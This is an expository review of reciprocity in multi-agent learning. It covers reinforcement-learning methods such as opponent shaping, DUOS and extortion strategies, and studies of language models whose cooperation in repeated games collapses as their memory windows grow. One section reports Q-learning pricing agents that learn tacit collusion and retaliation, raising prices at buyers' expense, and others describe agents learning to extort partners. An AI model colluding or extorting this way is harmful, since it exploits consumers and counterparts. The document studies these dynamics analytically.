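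MTBR is provably a partner strategy for a wide range of payoffs. Against a constant defector, it cooperates once every three rounds, as the all-or-none rule with k = 2 does. In a donation game, both therefore need a benefit of at least 1.5 times the cost to be partner strategies.

### Building reciprocity in

The training of these agents did not require them to reciprocate, but an agent can also be designed so that it must. The main difficulty is that most tasks have no single action that counts as cooperating. In a simulated orchard, for instance, cooperating might mean spending several minutes cleaning a river so that apples can grow for everyone.

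In 2018 Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich solved this by having agents learn two complete policies, one cooperative and one not, and switch between them according to what their partner does. This approximates tit for tat. The method needs policies for both players before the game starts. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, instead changed the reward so that agents benefited from matching how helpful their partners were. Alongside selfish learners, these agents improved outcomes for the whole group in two-player and five-player dilemmas.

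Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, dropped both requirements. Their agent never sees the partner's rewards. It predicts how the partner will respond to each of its own actions, and estimates the value of the result to the partner by swapping the two roles. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this value to its own, and a hostile policy by subtracting it. The method works only if both players have the same actions and similar incentives, although the exact payoffs can differ.

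The agent decides when to punish by comparing the partner's actions with what its own cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place. It adds each shortfall to a running total, and better behaviour reduces the total, but never below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for K steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. The threshold makes the agent lenient, and K works much like k in an all-or-none rule. The running total resembles the one in cumulative reciprocity, except that a partner can't build up credit for later defections.

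The main test paired this agent with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns only to increase its own reward. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that used only the cooperative policy averaged 0.7 points while PPO averaged 3.7. The next table shows the two players' combined payoffs when the agent switches policies.

| Game | Two PPO agents | Switching agent trained beforehand, with PPO | Switching agent still learning, with PPO | Best possible |
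|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

(In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator but risky otherwise. In the traveler's dilemma, each player gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other, though both do best by naming the highest.)

Punishment was less useful in the orchard. PPO did more cleaning when its partner could punish it, but the combined reward was 16, compared with 18 when the partner always cooperated and 14 for two PPO agents. The results varied too much between runs to rank the three reliably. Still, punishment probably helps less when poor results come from bad coordination, and an agent that disables its partner also loses its help with cleaning.

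Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, makes inferences about its partner instead of using a fixed switch. It also works when every interaction is a different game, or when it can only watch how a partner treats others.

### Shaping a partner's learning

Morri's agent makes defection unprofitable and relies on PPO to learn this. An agent can also try to directly influence what its partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Suppose A expects B to lend more often whenever lending has benefited B. A then has a reason to reward B's lending now, even if that lowers A's immediate payoff, because B will be more helpful once it has learned.

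The first well-known method, LOLA, dates from 2018. When a LOLA agent adjusts its policy, it calculates how the change would affect its partner's next learning step. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept defecting, whereas LOLA agents surprised their designers by learning tit for tat. LOLA requires the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning method, which a real agent would rarely know. M-FOS, from 2022, treats a series of matches as one long game and chooses a new policy for each match. It doesn't explicitly model how the partner learns, but in simple games it still observes the partner's policy.

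Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement too in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their agent, DUOS, plays a series of 20-round matches. Within a match, it responds only to the previous round. Between matches, a second network, whose memory lasts for the whole series, uses a summary of what happened to adjust the agent's policy. The researchers trained this network in advance to earn as much as possible over a series. After training, it uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen.

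When DUOS played a simple learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both at first cooperated about half the time. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When DUOS played its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's high cooperation therefore came from how DUOS changed its policy over time, which DUOS's one-round rule at any single point would not show.

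With a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end. But when DUOS trained against copies, each copy received the average of their two scores, which directly rewarded cooperating with a copy. The result therefore doesn't show that selfish agents will learn to cooperate unaided.

In a prisoner's dilemma tournament against eight other methods, DUOS had the highest average score, even though it lost six of its eight pairings. As in Axelrod's tournaments, a player could do well without beating its opponents. DUOS also ranked first on average over five games, but shaping failed in the most complex one, in which two agents collect coins on a grid. In that game, DUOS learned much like an ordinary agent and finished third of five.

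### Adapting to varied partners

Shaping works on partners that adapt and can exploit them, but in 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues explained how it can also lead to cooperation. Against a simple learner, the best approach is extortion, which means rewarding the partner for cooperating more while keeping the larger share of the gains. When two extortioners meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating. Agents need to train with both kinds of partner because they learn to extort by playing simple learners and move from extortion to cooperation by playing other shapers.

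In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show that agents can learn to reciprocate without special mechanisms. They trained sequence models to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. These networks choose each action using every earlier round of the current game. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a player with a random memory-1 rule, without being told which kind of partner it had.

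Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with one another, but they ended up defecting if the researchers removed the random players or told each agent at the start who its partner was.

The second result occurs because an agent that already knows its partner's rule doesn't need to work it out during the game. It therefore doesn't learn to adapt to what its partner does, and its partner can't influence it. This result is more surprising than the first, since extra information about a partner would seem to help.

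Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against random memory-1 players, and it learned to identify each one and find a good reply within a single game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion and earned more than its partner. When two such extortioners trained against each other, both became more cooperative, first within games and then across them.

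These agents use a long history to adapt, whereas grim trigger and cumulative reciprocity use it to punish. Adapting leaves each agent open to pressure from the other, and they cooperate because both are open to it.

The choice of training partners also seems to matter for other methods. In Lee and colleagues' tournaments, M-FOS agents trained only against simple learners scored among the lowest when they played copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS agents that had also trained against one another cooperated almost from the first match. Studies that train agents against different partners may therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same method is exploitative or cooperative.

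The sequence-model experiments covered only the prisoner's dilemma, in games of exactly 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues used that length to approximate an endless game and argue that it is long enough for their small networks. A more capable agent might anticipate the end and start to defect, as in the unraveling argument.

### When sellers learn to retaliate

Reciprocity between two agents can harm others. Two sellers in the same market face a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other.

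In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and in the main version they remembered only the last round of prices. They learned to charge more than competing sellers normally would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

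This is finite retaliation, much like an all-or-none rule, except that cooperation returns in steps. It deters undercutting without starting an endless price war. The sellers gain from cooperating at the expense of buyers, who pay more.

It is less clear whether this would happen in real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of simulated periods to settle on their prices, so a seller that changed its prices daily would need centuries. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined the algorithm in detail and saw no immediate reason for alarm. But the delay is a weakness of this form of Q-learning, and sellers could shorten it by training their programs in simulation first.

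## Language-model agents and the length of their history

A large language model can play a repeated game without training on that game, whereas the pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn their rules. The experimenter writes the rules and the recent moves into a prompt, and the model replies with its next move. It carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so its memory window, k, is the number of past rounds the prompt lists.

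In theory, a longer window often makes cooperation easier to sustain. In several experiments with language models, it has made cooperation collapse.

### Seven models and up to eighty rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play one another for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven openly available models in four games, with windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds, and ran each combination three times. The prompt listed the moves and payoffs in the window, gave the chance of another round as 99%, and told the model to maximise its long-run total. It also asked the model to reason in writing before choosing. (If games had really ended 1% of the time after each round, they would have lasted 100 rounds on average. The 378,000 reasoning records that Liu and colleagues report come to exactly 500 for each of the 756 runs, so the games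 apparently went on to the limit.)

The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, a public goods game, three players each had one point, and contributing it gave everyone half a point. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. Both received the lower number, and if the numbers differed, the player who named the lower one gained 2 more and the other lost 2. In the trust game, the two players had unequal roles, and only one could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. Impatience should not have been an obstacle in any of the four games, because grim trigger sustains full cooperation in all of them once the continuation probability reaches 0.625.

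The table shows how often the models cooperated with a window of two rounds and with a window of 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
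| Gemma 3 12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |

Cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, although for Mistral in the trust game it fell by only three points. In the other ten, it stayed at 90% or more with every window of at least two rounds. Every model's cooperation fell in at least one of the four games. Some memory was still better than none. With no history, six of the seven models contributed at most 11% of the time in the public goods game.

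The drop in cooperation rate sometimes overstates the loss in payoff. In the traveler's dilemma, only naming 5 counts as cooperation. Qwen's rate dropped from 89% to 8%, but its average payoff dropped only from 4.85 to 3.97, which suggests that the two copies settled on naming 4. GPT-OSS 20B lost much more in the prisoner's dilemma, where its average payoff fell from 189 to 114 and mutual defection yields 100.

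Pairs with long windows also seem to have started well and then deteriorated. Liu and colleagues report payoffs as a plain average and as a discounted average, in which each round counts 1% less than the one before, so the first 69 rounds carry half the weight. With a window of 80, Gemma's plain average in the trust game was 5.19 and its discounted average was 6.32. With a window of two, the figures were almost the same, at 8.59 and 8.79.

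### What the models wrote

A simple rule would produce this pattern. Suppose a model defects whenever its window of visible rounds includes a defection by its partner, and the partner defects by mistake in 1% of rounds. A window of two rounds then contains a mistake 2% of the time, and a window of 80 contains one 55% of the time. Punishment then leads to more punishment, as it did for the two firms that followed the same rule. A player that averaged over the window would behave differently, because one mistake in 80 rounds would hardly change the average.

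Liu and colleagues counted words in the models' written reasoning. With longer windows, words such as "trust" and "sustain" became rarer, by 57% in GPT-OSS 20B, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. In the ten combinations that kept cooperating, the ratio of forward-looking words to history-following and risk-averse ones averaged 0.50 with a window of 80, compared with 0.34 in the other 18.

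Liu and colleagues conclude that the models lose their intention to cooperate rather than become more suspicious. The word counts can't establish this, because a model that has already stopped cooperating has less reason to write about trust. The study gives better evidence that a model can notice old defections without punishing them. Some models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder, mentioned defections in up to about 90% of their explanations and still cooperated at high rates.

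### Changing the record, the window and the reasoning

In one test, Liu and colleagues kept the history window at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced the older rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. When only the latest two rounds were real, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. It recovered less when more of the real rounds were visible. The prompt listed 80 rounds in every version, so prompt length cannot explain the difference.

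Copies of the same model with different window lengths also played together. In a public goods group with one short-window player and two long-window players, the short-window copy of GPT-OSS 20B cooperated about 33 percentage points more often than the others. All three had played the same rounds, so the difference came from how much of that history each could see. In the trust game, a long-window copy of Llama 4 Scout cooperated 28 points less than its short-window partner. That result is harder to interpret because the two roles have different incentives, and the copies would need to swap roles to separate the effect of window length from that of role.

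With a window of 80 rounds, asking for a move without written reasoning raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations and lowered it in four, by the paper's own figures. In the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 7% of rounds with reasoning and 100% without it. Even without written reasoning, GPT-OSS 120B's cooperation in the same game fell from 91% to 2% as its window grew from two rounds to 80. OpenAI built the GPT-OSS models to reason before answering, so they may have reasoned even when not asked to.

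(The three-round results without reasoning look unreliable. Gemma never contributed to the public good at any other window but contributed 79% of the time at three rounds, close to its 71% with reasoning. Several other models show the same jump, as if these runs had included reasoning by mistake.)

Liu and colleagues trained a small add-on for Mistral 7B on public-goods explanations that emphasised the long run. With a window of 80, the model's cooperation in the public-goods game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. It also rose in the three games not used in training: from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game.

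The training explanations were selected for their style, regardless of the move that followed, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught the model to cooperate whatever the other player does. Two unconditional cooperators would also score 100% together, but a defector could exploit either of them. Playing the trained model against a constant defector would show whether it still reciprocates at all.

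### A hundred moving agents

The same problem can spread through a population. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a square whose opposite edges join. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose whether to cooperate and where to move, then played a prisoner's dilemma with all agents within a certain distance, with closer neighbours counting for more.

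The payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, minus 1 for every meeting. Two defectors who meet therefore each lose 1, scaled down by distance, so they would do better to avoid each other. The prompt could include up to three past rounds with each neighbour. In the main experiment, the prompt also gave the agent scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness.

| Past rounds listed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
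|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, with personalities | 90% | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| Neighbours per agent, with personalities | 17.6 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Cooperation, without personalities | 96% | 83% | 75% | 51% |

With no past rounds listed, the agents gathered into large, stable clusters of cooperators. With one round listed, clusters kept forming and collapsing as defectors invaded them. With three, the agents scattered and nearly all defected. They had slightly fewer neighbours than the 3.1 expected from random placement, so they were keeping apart.

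Agents with no listed history could still see their neighbours' current moves, which is all that tit for tat needs. The big drop in cooperation therefore came from giving agents a listed history when they already had enough information to reciprocate.

Hishiki and colleagues call memory length a critical parameter, but every run had 100 agents, so their results show a change of regime in a finite simulation rather than a phase transition in the strict sense. Memory length also comes only in whole rounds, so nobody can approach a critical value gradually. The mutation rate, which Hishiki and colleagues kept at 3%, would be a better parameter to vary.

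They also measured the tone of sentences in which agents mentioned the past, from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. The average was +0.60 with no listed rounds and −0.24 with three. In the first 30 steps, before the groups had settled, the averages were already +0.49 and −0.09. Hishiki and colleagues take this as evidence that the model itself interprets longer histories more negatively. But 30 steps are enough for the groups to have had different experiences, and agents that had met more defectors would write more negatively. Giving several agents the same past and hiding different amounts of it would be a better test.

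### Response strength in different models

None of these experiments measures how strongly a model responds to its partner. When players can only cooperate or defect, response strength, r, is the chance that a player cooperates after its partner cooperated minus the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. Tit for tat has r = 1, and a player that ignores its partner has r = 0.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports both chances for 25 models from seven companies, based on ten cooperation games that include four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games. The models had access to the whole history and were told in advance when the game would end, usually after ten rounds.

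The last column of the table shows how often two copies of a model would eventually cooperate if they responded only to each other's last move. This rate, calculated from those two chances, is q/(1 − r), where q is the chance of cooperating after a defection.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | r | Long-run rate with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 | 38% |
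| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.71 | 5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 0.49 | 36% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 0.28 | 32% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 | 21% |

Affonso calls Claude Opus 4.6 a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Flash a grudge-holder. Both types cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation. A strict reciprocator cooperates less than 10% of the time after a defection, and a grudge-holder less than 3%. (By these limits GPT-4.1 is also a grudge-holder, although Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.)

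Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash have nearly the same response strength, but the small difference matters a great deal over time. Two copies of Claude sometimes overlook a defection and start cooperating again, whereas two copies of Gemini almost never do. Both models are much harsher than generous tit for tat.

The two percentages don't support Affonso's comparison of strict reciprocators with tit for tat and grudge-holders with grim trigger. Tit for tat never cooperates just after a defection, so by these limits it would count as a grudge-holder. Grim trigger differs from tit for tat in how it treats a partner that has gone back to cooperating. If the partner defects only in the second of ten rounds, tit for tat cooperates after all eight of the cooperative moves it can answer, and grim trigger after only one. An average over many partners hides this difference.

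The announced ending also affects the figures. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time in round 9 and 57% in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defections lower its rate after cooperation even if it reciprocated perfectly until then. Nine of the larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, while the other 16 also played against one another, so part of the difference between models may come from their partners.

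Cooperation rates can vary as much between models from one company as between models from different companies. Overall cooperation was 50% for GPT-4o Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, both small OpenAI models. Among Google's models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Tournaments with selection

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into a population where successful players multiplied. They ran seven tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs. The standard design began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten familiar strategies, including tit for tat, grim trigger and Gradual, and of agents based on OpenAI and Google models. In each of five phases, every player met every other, and each strategy's numbers then changed in proportion to the square of its relative score.

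The language models nearly always survived. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors, and in one tournament Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals. OpenAI's models did badly in hostile populations because they kept cooperating. Claude 3 Haiku, which appeared only in the last tournament, was the most willing to resume cooperation after a partner had exploited it. It still did better than OpenAI's model when the two met.

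Payne and Alloui-Cros also varied how soon matches ended. In one tournament the continuation probability was 25%, below the 50% that grim trigger needs with these payoffs, so no threat of later punishment could have made cooperation worthwhile. The models often discussed the likely length of the match in their explanations, and they played differently when that length changed.

Each of the main tournaments ran only once, so chance may have decided some of the results. The tournaments also can't show what a long history does, because matches averaged about ten rounds at most and the prompt never listed more than 20 moves.

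### Apologies and compensation

Even if models rarely overlook a defection, they might repair the damage by apologising. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues tested this in *From Apology to Action* (2026) with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. They told two copies of a model that a round of the prisoner's dilemma had just ended with a particular outcome. Each copy decided whether to apologise and could write a message of up to 30 words. After seeing the other's decision and message, each chose its next move, and the scenario ended. In a second experiment, a player that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points.

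The table covers scenarios in which A had defected while B cooperated. The second and third columns come from the first experiment and show how often each player cooperated after A apologised. The other columns come from the second experiment.

| Model | A cooperated | B cooperated | A paid compensation | Both cooperated, with payment | Both cooperated, apology only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
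| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 | One case only |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | No cases |

Apologies alone did not reliably restore cooperation. After Gemini apologised for its own defection, it nearly always cooperated, but its partner cooperated less than half the time. When Gemini also paid compensation, both players cooperated in every case. With Claude, cooperation was less common when compensation was paid, and with Mistral, payment did almost nothing to restore cooperation.

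An apology also did not reliably predict whether the apologiser would cooperate next. After mutual defection, Claude cooperated 79% of the time if it had apologised and 51% if it had not, while Mistral cooperated 49% of the time after apologising and 94% otherwise. The models chose when to apologise and pay, so whatever led to that choice may explain these differences. Assigning apologies at random would show whether apologising itself affects cooperation.

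Some of the failures were probably misunderstandings. Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection. In the second experiment, Claude apologised 13 times in scenarios where it had cooperated, and each time both copies then defected.

A second or third round would have shown whether B returned to cooperation, but the experiment ends too early. When a player repairs cooperation under contrite tit for tat, the partner defects once in return, so Ufeoshi and colleagues would record the first round of the repair as a failure of mutual cooperation. Many of Gemini's unanswered apologies fit this description.

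In one exception to the pattern in the memory experiments, a longer history helped because it included mutual cooperation. When Mistral had cooperated and its partner, another copy of Mistral, had defected, both apologised and then defected in all 30 cases where the prompt showed no earlier rounds. When the prompt added one earlier round, both cooperated in 103 of 480 cases, and in nearly all of those the earlier round had been mutual cooperation.

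### Explaining the conflict with theory

The best-supported explanation for the collapse is that longer windows contain more defections. Replacing old rounds with invented cooperative ones restored much of the cooperation, and Mistral's record of an earlier good round also supports this explanation. In the groups with mixed windows, the visible record affected behaviour even though the players shared the same past. People may react similarly. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people also cooperated less when their memory was very long.

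It is less clear whether the models take old defections as evidence of bad intentions or just continue whatever pattern fills the prompt. Changing old defections into cooperation alters both the pattern and the apparent intention, so this test can't separate the two explanations. A better test would keep the number of defections constant and change their timing. A partner that defected in rounds 1 to 4 and then cooperated for 76 rounds has probably changed its ways, while one that defected in the last four rounds probably has not. A model that judged intentions should treat these partners differently.

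The wording and setting of a game can change cooperation as much as memory does. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in nearly every round of Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma when it could see any history, but in only 20% of rounds across Affonso's games. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8% of the time in Affonso's games, but 90% or more among the moving agents with no listed history. Adding personalities to the moving agents lowered cooperation by 57 percentage points when one past round was listed. Among moving agents without personalities, listing three past rounds instead of none lowered cooperation by 45 points. These effects make it hard to predict how a model will behave in other settings, but they don't explain why cooperation fell when agents saw more past rounds, because the instructions stayed the same within each comparison.

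Pairing copies of the same model may make the decline worse, because a model that retaliates too readily always meets a partner that does the same. A partner that retaliates less could end the cycle of retaliation, as under the linear rule for two firms. Liu and colleagues mixed agents with different history windows but did not mix models. Affonso, as well as Payne and Alloui-Cros, had different models play one another but did not vary how much history the models received. These experiments therefore can't separate this explanation from the others.

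The absence of selection may explain much of the conflict, but this has not been tested either. Theoretical results on memory concern which rules can sustain cooperation, or which rules spread when better ones replace worse ones. The models in the memory experiments kept playing as their training had led them to, however badly they scored. Payne and Alloui-Cros let successful models multiply, but the way each model played did not change. After extra training, Mistral 7B cooperated with a window of 80 rounds, as theory would lead one to expect. To test selection directly, researchers could give each model many different instructions for using its history, keep the ones that earn most against varied partners, and see whether those instructions still fail when the window is long.
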